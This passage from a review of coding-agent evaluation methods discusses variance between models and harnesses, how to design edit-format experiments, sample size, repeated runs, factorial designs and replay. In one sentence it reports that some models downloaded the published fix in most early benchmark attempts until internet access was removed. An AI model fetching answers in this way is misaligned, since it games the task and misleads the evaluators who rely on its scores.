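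Bulut's analysis suggests why interactions between models and harnesses can look negligible in one study and important in another. The formula fits both benchmarks significantly worse without the pair effect, even though that effect accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variance where models and harnesses cross. That share is small because the differences between models are so large. When a developer has already chosen a model and is comparing harnesses, the model effect is constant, and the pair effect makes up 27% of the remaining variance in the SWE-bench core and about 31% on Terminal-Bench. Leaving out the pair effect therefore does little harm when ranking models or predicting scores, but it could easily lead to the wrong choice of harness.

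### The same question measured in outcomes

Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in their study of three models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. They ran every model in every harness, so their data has none of the gaps found in leaderboard data. But they analysed raw outcomes, solved or failed, while Bulut analysed abilities.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share without tasks and runs |
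|---|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% | |
| Model | 2.65% | 80% |
| Harness | 0.29% | 9% |
| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% | 11% |
| Variation between runs on the same task | 65.0% | |

The model's share of the variance, 2.65%, looks small because single outcomes vary so much. If one model solves 60% of tasks and another solves 40%, most developers would consider the gap large, yet it explains only 4% of the variance in outcomes. The other 96% comes from each model solving some tasks and failing others.

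Without tasks and run-to-run variation, the shares are 80%, 9% and 11%, similar to the 81%, 14% and 5% in Bulut's SWE-bench core. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because gaps between high scores count for much more in log-odds than in raw outcomes, and most scores in this study were above 95%.

The result also depends heavily on Inkling, the weakest of the three models and the one most affected by the harness. Repeating the calculation from the published pass rates without Inkling attributes about a third of the variance to the model, a sixth to the harness and half to their interaction. The remaining differences are so small that luck could explain many of them. Even so, the recalculation shows that the claim "the model matters about nine times as much as the harness" applies to these three models, not to coding agents in general.

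### Why leaderboards cannot isolate an edit format

Bulut, Liu and Hardy all warn that their estimates are not causal. Teams choose a model and a harness together, tune one to the other, and presumably submit the combinations that worked. The resulting estimates can be misleading. In Ge's ranking of harnesses, those that appear only once, with a strong model, tend to rank high, while Claude Code comes 65th out of 72.

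Even a perfect estimate of a harness's effect would measure the effect of the whole program, not the effect of edit format alone. In principle, a researcher could add edit format to the formula as a property of each harness, much as Bulut uses a task's repository to help explain its difficulty. But the leaderboard does not record edit formats, and Liu found that only 61 of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions clearly name a single model.

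Looking up each harness's edit format would not isolate the format's effect either. The ten harnesses in Bulut's core provide only nine independent differences, while Rombaut's survey describes harnesses on 12 dimensions, so many combinations of component effects would fit the data equally well. Components also tend to occur together. For example, harnesses that dictate the order of the steps tend to build their own code search. And because Aider and OpenCode choose the edit format to suit the model, some of the format's effect would be included in the pair effect, along with the effects of version changes and luck.

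## What published experiments hold fixed, and how to design a better one

Researchers who run their own comparisons can choose what to hold fixed, but their papers often don't say enough for a reader to check that they did. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, examined 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. For each one, they looked at five things that can differ between conditions:

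- the harness's own code, including its built-in prompt and tools
- the configuration that users add to it, such as instruction files and settings
- the model, with its version and sampling settings
- the tasks and their wording
- who answers when the agent asks a question, which may be a person, another model or nobody

### What 325 experiments report

| Information in the paper | Experiments | Share |
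|---|---|---|
| Version of every model | 238 | 73% |
| Cost of a session, in any unit | 165 | 51% |
| How much repeated sessions varied | 93 | 29% |
| Which tools the model could call | 78 | 24% |
| Full logs of every attempt | 31 | 10% |
| Exact version of every harness | 15 | 5% |
| When the experiment ran | 5 | 2% |

The comparisons were better than this reporting suggests. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their configurations, 191 included at least one comparison that changed only the harness. However, in 115 experiments, at least one comparison changed both the model and the harness. In 50 of those, the authors credited a difference to their new agent as a whole, though 43 of the 50 also tested the harness by itself.

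The figure of 191 may be too high. Baltes and Treude counted a factor as fixed if the paper described no change in it, even if the paper never gave its value. A team that tested two edit tools a month apart on the same hosted model would therefore count as having changed only the harness, even if the provider had updated the model in between. The figure also includes swaps of whole harnesses, which don't isolate any one component.

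Language models did most of this audit. Claude models screened 21,654 search results and selected the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol then independently answered 21 questions about each experiment. Where their answers differed, both models were called again as judges, and Baltes marked the last 32 disputed answers as unclear.

The two models disagreed on 8.5% of the codes for the 278 experiments that both had identified. They found 358 experiments in total, so they often differed on what counted as one. Baltes and Treude warn that language models may agree with each other more than with people, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that the codes are accurate. The counts for harness versions are safer than those for who answered the agent's questions, because the models disagreed about harness versions in only 5 of the 278 experiments and about who answered in 62.

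The audit also covered only the text of the papers. In 153 of the 310 experiments reported without exact harness versions, every harness was open source or the paper linked to its code, so a determined reader might still find the version in the code.

### One harness, 35 releases

A missing version number matters because harnesses change quickly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per release. They used the same model throughout, running it on their own server.

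Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The resolve rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend.

Some of the changes were abrupt. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens, with the same resolve rate of 26%. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool output reached the model. A study that tested one edit format on each version would have found a large difference in token use that had nothing to do with editing.

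The evidence on tokens is stronger than the evidence on resolve rates. The resolve rate ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this variation to real changes in the harness because repeated runs gave similar results. But the two runs of a release still disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. With only 50 tasks, that much disagreement is enough to make the best and worst of 35 equally good releases differ by about ten points. The study could also easily have missed a small improvement over time.

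### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model edits code better with line hashes or with string replacement, which the experiments by Bölük and nwyin left open. It first has to decide whether "line hashes" includes the tool's instructions and error messages. If it is interested only in the notation, it has to make everything else as equal as possible, and will need a list of what changes along with it:

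| What changes with the format | How to deal with it |
|---|---|
| The file view, which shows labels only for line hashes | Show the same view in both conditions, or count the view as part of the format |
| The instructions | Give each format a description and one example, and spend equal effort on tuning them |
| Error messages | Report the same kinds of error in the same detail |
| Syntax checks after an edit | Switch them on or off for both formats |
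| The length of prompts and replies | Measure it, and count the runs that reach a limit |

If the team can't equalise something on the list, the result will be about a bundle of changes, and the paper should say so.

Next, the team records the exact harness release or commit, the container images and the dated version of the model. A hosted model can still change under the same name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed their agent versions and model names, but the provider decided which build of a model ran. The best protection is to alternate the two conditions on the same machines, so that any change affects both. If one format runs in March and the other in April, no statistical test can separate the effect of the format from the effect of anything else that changed between the runs.

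Both conditions also need the same limits on time, steps and tokens, but equal limits can still favour one side. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a simple harness over ten rounds, using GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. The new harness gained 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 at that setting, but only 2.3 at the setting above it. They think the second gain was smaller partly because the limits suited the first setting, while longer reasoning pushed more attempts past the time limit. As with context windows, the limits should be generous, and a paper should report how many attempts reach them in each condition.

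The team should decide before the first run how to score attempts that end early. Liu and Han scored attempts that hit a limit the same way as any other, which usually meant a failure, but excluded attempts lost to infrastructure faults. They also cut off internet access, because in early runs DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

### How many tasks are enough

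Because the McNemar test uses only the tasks on which the two formats disagree, the number of tasks needed depends on how often that happens:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

Here d is the share of tasks on which the conditions disagree, and g is the true gap between their resolve rates. The constant 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the full version, which amounts to replacing d with d − g². For small gaps the two are almost the same.

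If switching formats changes the outcome on 5.6% of tasks, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 7.85 × 0.056 / 0.02², or about 1,100 tasks. The outcome would differ on about 62 of them, with 42 solved only with one format and 20 only with the other. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, enough to detect a gap of about 3 points if outcomes differ at the same rate.

| True gap | Tasks needed if 5.6% disagree | If 13% disagree |
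|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,100 | 2,550 |
| 5 points | 180 | 410 |
| 10 points | Impossible | 100 |

A disagreement rate of 13% is realistic. On their 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same harness. The 10-point gap in the first column is impossible because two conditions' scores can't differ by more than the share of tasks on which the conditions disagree.

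The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, describes a gain of 3.0 points in its own results as more informative than one of 3.5, because the conditions compared for the smaller gain disagreed much less often.

Small benchmarks can detect only large differences. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks, where the smallest significant result is six wins and no losses, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. In simulations based on how often real agents disagreed, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for the test to have 80% power.

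Adding tasks that both formats solve, or that neither solves, doesn't help detect a difference between them. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Among the top thirty, McNemar tests showed no significant difference between any two submissions ranked next to each other. Leaving out the tasks that the top twenty all solved or all failed made the spread of scores look twice as wide, but adjacent submissions still didn't differ significantly, because a McNemar test uses only the tasks that one submission solved and the other failed.

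The team can estimate the rate of disagreement in a small pilot, but has to be careful with standard power calculators, many of which assume two separate groups of tasks. Kotawala shows that a common way of adjusting their output for pairing gives about half as many tasks as needed. For scores of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.30 between them, the adjustment gives 515 tasks instead of the correct 1,028.

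A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that two formats are equally good. To support that claim, the team can choose a margin in advance and check whether a confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within it. Liu and Han did this with 90% intervals. For one model, which they ran twice in each harness on the larger task set, they could rule out differences of more than 3.2 points between any two harnesses.

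### Running the same thing again

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* how much luck can affect a score. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with the same settings, on 15 tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. It scored 0.733 on the first run and 0.867 on the second. The second run solved two tasks that the first had failed, and the other 13 results were the same.

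In the same study, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Repeating a run with nothing changed can move a score by two tasks, so Zhang and colleagues present their harness results as rough estimates. The repeated runs differed even though both used a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Another language model played the customer, so some of the variation may have come from its replies.

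Rerunning the evaluation unchanged is therefore a useful control. If two runs with string replacement differ on 12% of tasks, and a run with string replacement differs from one with line hashes on 13%, most of the difference between the formats is noise. Even many differences don't show that line hashes helped some tasks and harmed others, and *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns against reading them that way. If an agent solves a task half the time with either format, the results will differ in half of all paired runs of that task, even though the format has no effect on it.

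Repeats reduce this noise, but they can't replace additional tasks. With n tasks and r runs per condition, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

(B + W / r) / n

where B measures how much the format's true effect differs from task to task, and W measures the noise between runs. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) shows that repeating the same tasks can add little information. The study ran 13 repeats of 36 editing tasks in R, which gave 468 pairs for each model. Because repeats of the same task tended to give similar results, those pairs carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones, by the study's own correction factors.

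Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of runs with a power analysis. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, that analysis calls for about nine runs to detect a gain of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. These numbers match the standard formula for comparing two averages when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. They account for random variation between runs on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not for the possibility that other tasks would give a different result.

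An experiment with only one task has to rely on repeated runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. Results varied more between runs of a single combination than between the averages of the six combinations. The researchers estimate that reliably telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

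To compare edit formats, a sensible plan is to use as many different tasks as the budget allows and run each one two or three times per format. The team can then average each task's runs under each format, subtract one format's average from the other's, and calculate a confidence interval from those differences across tasks. Treating every run as a separate task would make the result look far more certain than it is.

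### Did the agent use the treatment, and what did it cost?

As with optional search tools, even a large experiment is uninformative if the agent never uses what the team is testing. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments let models either retry or skip a failed data request. No model skipped in 120 attempts. The researchers point out that no sample size can fix this, because the data contain no examples of skipping. After they limited the number of requests, models skipped 38 times in 120 attempts.

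In an experiment on edit formats, the model may bypass the edit tool, for instance by changing files through the shell. The team should report the share of edits that went through the tool, how many the tool rejected and how many retries followed. The main result should still include every task.

A paper that reports costs should list cached input, other input and output tokens separately, because providers charge less for cached input. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model and the same job, and calculated from list prices that a run cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the difference came from caching, which a single token total would not show. Only 28 of the 325 experiments in the audit reported even input and output separately. Costs should also include failed attempts, which used 2.7 times as many tokens as successful ones in Ben Sghaier's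 study.

Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on undisclosed harnesses, propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every published score. It has seven parts:

- where the agent runs and with what limits
- its tools
- how the harness handles context
- the agent loop and its rules for retrying
- what the harness logs
- how it checks the model's work
- what permissions the agent has

Baltes and Treude note that the card leaves out the harness version, date and cost, which would be easy to add. Liu and colleagues also want leaderboards to record the model, harness and version in a machine-readable form. Task-by-task results are at least as important, because nobody else can repeat a paired test without them.

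### When the answer depends on something else

So far the team has compared the two formats in one version of the harness. Suppose it also wonders whether feedback on syntax errors matters, and runs all four combinations. This is a factorial design, here with invented scores:

| | No error feedback | Error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **String replacement** | 60 | 65 |
| **Line hashes** | 58 | 75 |

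Line hashes lower the score by 2 points without feedback and raise it by 10 with feedback. Their average effect is (−2 + 10) / 2 = 4 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 10 − (−2) = 12 points. The average is correct but would mislead almost any developer, because no harness in the table gains 4 points from line hashes.

Testing one change at a time would have been worse. From a starting score of 60, the team would have seen line hashes lower the score by 2 points and feedback raise it by 5. It would probably have kept the feedback, dropped line hashes and stopped at 65, without finding the combination that scores 75.

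An interaction is also harder to detect than an average effect. If the format's two effects are independent and equally noisy, their difference has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many tasks as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Lin and colleagues' automatically improved harness shows how easy it is to see an interaction where there may be none. Their agent had changed four parts of a harness that began with only a shell: the long-term memory, the tools, the system prompt and the middleware, which here makes the agent check its work before finishing. They then added each part to the original harness separately:

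| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

On the hard tasks, the memory alone scored 10 points higher than all four changes together, though the full set scored slightly higher over all 89 tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interfere with each other. The separate gains from the memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3.

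That sum leaves out the system prompt, which lost 2.3 points by itself and is also part of the complete harness. All four effects add up to 8.8 points, and the remaining shortfall of 1.5 points is equivalent to little more than one task. On the hard tasks, the memory gained 11.6 points while the other three changes lost 5.0, 1.7 and 5.0. Adding these effects gives a predicted score of 51.6% for the complete harness, close to its actual 53.3%.

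So the memory alone could have beaten the full set on hard tasks because each of the other changes did some harm there. Interactions may still exist, since several could cancel out, and three tasks out of 30 is weak evidence. To test for interactions, Lin and colleagues would have to run the other ten of the 16 possible combinations. They would also need new tasks, because their agent had developed the changes on these 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the complete harness led the original by only 0.4 points.

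### Testing 16 of 32 combinations

Every additional on-or-off feature doubles the number of combinations. Baltes and Treude plan to study five such features, which gives 32 possible versions of a harness, but they intend to run only 16.

They want to build on a harness that other teams can share. It must be open source, work with both commercial and open-weight models, have releases that researchers can pin, and allow separately versioned extensions. Six of the 11 harnesses they checked met all four requirements: Codex CLI, OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenHands, Qwen Code and pi. They chose pi, partly because it leaves out many features that others build in. The five extensions are a permission gate, subagents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a different method of shortening the conversation. One open-weight and one commercial model will attempt the same tasks repeatedly with every selected combination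 of extensions.

A standard way to choose the 16 is to keep the combinations with one, three or all five extensions switched on. Each extension is then on in eight combinations and off in the other eight. The average effect of the to-do list is the average score of the eight versions with it minus the average score of the eight without it. Every run contributes to every estimate, so this is much more efficient than five separate experiments.

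The drawback is that some effects can't be told apart. If +1 means an extension is on and −1 means it is off, the product of the values for the permission gate and subagents equals the product of the values for the other three extensions in all 16 combinations. An interaction between the gate and subagents therefore looks the same in the results as a three-way interaction among the planning mode, the to-do list and the shortening method.

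Baltes and Treude assume that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible, citing a study of configurable software where pairwise interactions were the most common. That is a reasonable starting point, but agents may behave differently. For example, shortening the conversation might delete a plan the model wrote in planning mode, and a to-do list might preserve it. The list would then help most when planning mode and conversation shortening were both on, and the analysis would attribute that benefit to the permission gate and subagents.

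The 16 scores can't reveal this mistake, because estimating one overall average, five average effects and ten pairwise interactions uses all of them and leaves none to test the assumption. If an important interaction appeared between two seemingly unrelated extensions, running the other 16 combinations would show whether it was real.

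## Realism against control: what an isolated result says about a full agent

Even a well-designed experiment shows only how two edit formats compare under its own conditions. In a single-step test like Diff-XYZ, few things besides the formats themselves could cause a gap between them. A real agent also searches, retries after errors and runs tests, and any of these can shrink or widen the gap. Diff-XYZ warns against treating its findings as predictions of performance in production and leaves the quantitative link to real systems for future work.

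### From 15 points to 2

Suppose a new format raises the share of edits that apply on the first try from 80% to 95%, and the agent works out the right change in 60% of tasks. If every task needs one edit and the agent can't retry, the resolve rate rises from 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% to 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. The 15-point gain in the single-step test becomes a 9-point gain here because applying an edit doesn't resolve the task if the change itself is wrong.

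If the agent can retry a rejected edit once, with the same chance of success as before, the old format fails both times in 4% of cases (0.20²) and the new one in 0.25% (0.05²).

| Retries allowed | Old format | New format | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 57.0% | 9.0 points |
| One | 57.6% | 59.85% | 2.25 |
| Two | 59.5% | 60.0% | 0.5 |

This calculation assumes that the format doesn't affect whether the agent finds the right change, that edits that apply are equally likely to be correct in both formats, and that retries have no downside. It also assumes that a retry is independent of the failure before it, which is probably the least realistic assumption.

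### When retries recover less

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often retries of whole tasks succeed. GPT-5.4 mini attempted 75 real Python bugs six times each, and about 60% of the attempts passed. When the team restarted the 181 failed attempts from the original code with the same prompt, 29.8% passed. Failed attempts come disproportionately from hard tasks, so a retry is less likely to pass than an average attempt. The team also retried each failure another four times with some record of what had gone wrong, and for 63 of the 181 failures, none of the five retries passed.

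Rejected edits may be easier to recover from than failed tasks. If the agent recovers from a rejected edit with probability r in either format, the new format's gain in the example is 9 × (1 − r) points. At Ye's rate of about 30%, the gain would be 6.3 points. In SWE-agent's logs, agents recovered from a single failed edit 57% of the time, which would make the gain about 4 points.

The gain can also exceed 9 points. If three edits must all apply for a task to succeed, the new format gains 21 points without retries and 6.5 points with one independent retry per edit. Failed edits may fill the context window or distract the model. If the old format's extra failures lowered the chance of finding the right change from 60% to 55%, the gain after one retry would be 7 points instead of 2.25.

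Some agents can recover from a rejected edit. *RealClawBench* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 run whose first edit failed because the quoted text didn't match the file. The model reread the file, corrected the edit and completed the task.

Other agents give up after a tool fails. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools failed for two calls and then worked again. In ten of 816 runs, the agent gave up and returned an empty patch, and in all ten the first call to fail was an edit. The model Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs in which the editor failed first, and in none of the 87 in which the shell did. The agent's earlier actions determined which tool failed first, so this doesn't prove that editor failures are more likely to make an agent give up. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports that unresolved runs had more edits whose search text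 didn't match the file, but a hard task could cause both the mismatches and the failure to resolve it.

### A measured link between edits and resolved tasks

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Edit*, have since tested the link that Glukhov's team left open, though with their own single-step benchmark. In their harness, the main model describes a change in words and a separate editor model writes it into the file. They tested four editors on PR-Edit, a set of 500 single-step edits from GitHub pull requests, and then in the same agent on SWE-bench Verified:

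| Editor | PR-Edit score | Successful edits in the agent | Tasks resolved | Cost of main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 68.6% | 68.5% | $232 |
| GPT-5 nano | 66.4% | 82.0% | 70.0% | $207 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as an editor | 68.4% | 81.1% | 69.9% | $216 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.5% | 96.9% | 72.0% | $180 |

PR-Edit scores and resolve rates are closely correlated (r = 0.98), but the correlation is based on only four editors. Zhang and colleagues call the ranking strictly monotonic, although the middle two editors swap places between the two measures.

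The share of successful edits is 28 points higher with the strongest editor than with the weakest, but the resolve rate is only 3.5 points higher. If each task had needed one edit and the agent could never recover from a failed one, it would have resolved about 51% of tasks with the weakest editor (72.0 × 68.6 / 96.9). It resolved 68.5%, so it evidently recovered from most failures, but its main model cost 29% more than with the strongest editor.

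The four editors differ in ability as well as in how they write edits. A closer test of format compared two trained versions of Qwen3-8B, one limited to search-and-replace and one that could also rewrite the whole file. Having both formats available raised the PR-Edit score by 1.4 points and the resolve rate by 0.5, which is probably within the noise. It also cut the cost by 12%.

### Real requests, single replies

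Single-step tests can be more realistic than Diff-XYZ, which gives the model the finished repair and asks only for the diff. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses requests that developers made during their own work, collected through a VS Code extension. Many are terse, such as "do not use R style, use python style". Experienced programmers wrote tests for 109 problems, and the team translated the problems into other languages to make 540.

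The model always returns the whole file, which holds the edit format fixed. The team varied the context instead, starting with the instruction and the code, then adding the passage the user had highlighted, and then the cursor position. These are the success rates of seven models from 2025, in percent:

| Model | Code only | With highlighting | With highlighting and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
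| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

Highlighting helped five of the seven models. Adding the cursor position then helped two, hurt four and made no difference to one. Most of these effects are small, and the 540 problems provide less evidence than 540 independent problems would because they are versions of the same 109. GLM-4.6's gain of 3.5 points from highlighting, for example, is equivalent to solving about four more of the original problems in all five languages.

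EDIT-Bench keeps the wording of real requests but leaves out searching, retrying and testing. The annotators also removed problems that remained too ambiguous to test, although ambiguity is common in real work.

Across 17 models, EDIT-Bench scores correlated only weakly with SWE-bench scores (r = 0.32, p = 0.2). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7. SWE-Edit found a much closer correlation, but it changed only the editor inside one agent, whereas EDIT-Bench compared whole models, which also differ in how well they search and plan. A single-step editing test may therefore be better at predicting how an editor will perform in a given agent than at ranking models as agents.

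### The case for testing whole systems

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding benchmarks should measure the whole system developers use, not just one model in one harness. Their company, Tessl, has built a system in which one agent splits a feature request into smaller issues, others write the code, and others review and test it. A reviewing agent might catch a badly placed edit that would go unnoticed in a simpler system, so how much a poor edit format hurts results depends partly on the rest of the system.

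Users can also change files during a session. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of real coding sessions and found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them. After such a change, the text a model quotes in an edit may no longer match the file, and line hashes are supposed to detect this. Neither Bölük nor nwyin changed files while the agent was working, so their results may understate the value of that check.

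Tan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on user edits. While an agent worked on a SWE-bench Verified task, their program changed the relevant code in a way that conflicted with the repair, then told the agent that the user had made the change. The average resolve rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points. For seven of the models, the team also tried small edits that didn't conflict with the repair, and the average fell by only 0.1 points, so the conflict caused the larger drop, not the interruption. The experiment adds one realistic event and keeps its effect measurable, but the edits were deliberately wrong, and the logs don't show how often real users' edits conflict with a repair. The agents also had only a shell, so the results don't show which edit tool works best when the user makes a conflicting change.

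Isolated tests can also undervalue something that helps only later in a run. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For one question, about the political party of a governor of Hawaii, the agent first found a passage that named the governor but not the party. On its own, the passage didn't contain the answer, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whom to search for next.

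The team deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. A document's value in these reruns was almost uncorrelated with its value to a model that saw only that document and the question (ρ = −0.026). Random variation between runs could explain part of this, because deleting the typical document made no difference to the result. The agent also used a small model and did no coding, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller in code search.

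Isolation doesn't always make an agent look better. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) had six models set up a project, fix an issue and write tests for the fix, first as separate jobs with correct inputs for each, then as one continuous job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 78%, 40% and 67% of the separate jobs, but only 12% of the continuous ones. Much of that drop is to be expected, since three independent jobs with those success rates would all succeed 21% of the time.

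Some individual scores rose in the continuous job. Claude's score for how well its fix worked when run went from 57 to 90, which Guan and colleagues attribute to repeated cycles of writing, running and fixing. But the grading also changed. In the continuous job, the grader could use the agent's own tests if it judged them good enough, and those tests may have been easier to pass.

### Why a whole-system score is not enough

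Gorinova and colleagues accept the main objection to relying on whole-system scores, which is that they can show that something failed but not what to fix. A team that sees its resolve rate drop after an update still has to run ablations to find out whether the search tool, the edit tool or something else caused the drop. They compare measuring components and measuring the whole system to unit testing and integration testing in software, and want benchmarks to do both.

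*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified need both more reading and more editing, so the benchmark alone can't show which of the two leads to errors.

Several designs fall between a single-step test and a comparison of whole systems:

| Design | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One switch in a fixed agent loop | Searching, retrying and testing | Precision, because runs can diverge before the first edit |
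| Replay from a saved state | A situation that a real agent reached | Any effect of the format before that point |
| Single-step test, then confirmation in an agent | A full run for the best candidates | Formats that score badly at first but would do well with retries |

Bölük's and Fan's experiments used a switch in a fixed loop. Replay is newer, and researchers have mostly used it to explain failures rather than to compare edit formats.

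### Replay from a saved state

In a replay experiment, the harness restores an agent's run to a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. To compare edit formats, a team could restore runs to the point just before the first edit and continue each run several times with each format. The agent would already have found the code, so differences in its earlier search couldn't affect the comparison.

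The restored state must be the same as the original. *ReplayRCA* (2026) re-executes every earlier action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte. It then compares the changed action with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue from there. Without the placebo, a run that succeeded the second time by luck would look like evidence for the change.

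Recorded sessions from real developers are harder to restore because the original files and installed packages may be missing. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes agents that rebuild the workspace, replay the recorded tool calls and repair whatever produces different results. Another agent scores how closely each result matches the record, to show how faithful the reconstruction is.

Replay also requires the model's context to be recoverable from the record. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, show that it can't be recovered when the harness has compacted the conversation. They tried replay on 499 runs in which agents only had to find the right files, and the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a practical number of replays. Changing the edit format might have a larger effect because it applies to every later edit, but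 measuring that effect would probably still take many replays.

Replay could also test whether failed edits harm later work. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes changing what the agent sees from changing its environment. A rejected edit adds an error message to the conversation but leaves the file unchanged, so a researcher can delete the failed call and its message and compare how the agent continues with and without them. An incorrect edit that is applied also changes the file. Deleting only its record from the conversation would leave a conversation that doesn't match the code, so measuring the edit's full effect requires restarting from before it was made.

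Switching edit formats partway through a run creates a similar mismatch. The saved conversation contains the first format's instructions, and its file views may lack the labels that a line-hash format needs. The team could avoid this by using the same file view in both conditions and replacing the instructions before the agent continues. It should also take starting points from runs with each format, because the format may affect what the agent does before its first edit.

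### Screening first, then confirming in an agent

For a team choosing among many formats, the most practical design is probably a single-step test followed by a full comparison of the formats that remain. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one full run on SWE-bench Verified at about $200, so testing every idea that way is expensive. The risk is discarding a good format too early, because a format with more rejected edits can still be the better choice if its errors are easy to correct and its other failures are rarer.

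A small pilot with the full agent can show whether a larger comparison is worth running. Suppose edits in the new format again apply on the first try 15 percentage points more often, the agent finds the right change in 60% of tasks, and the pilot shows that it recovers from 80% of rejected edits. The expected gain in tasks solved is then 0.60 × 15 × 0.20 = 1.8 percentage points. If the two formats differed in outcome on 5.6% of tasks, detecting that gain reliably would take about 1,360 tasks, far more than SWE-bench Verified has. The team would learn more from comparing the number of retries and the cost per task.
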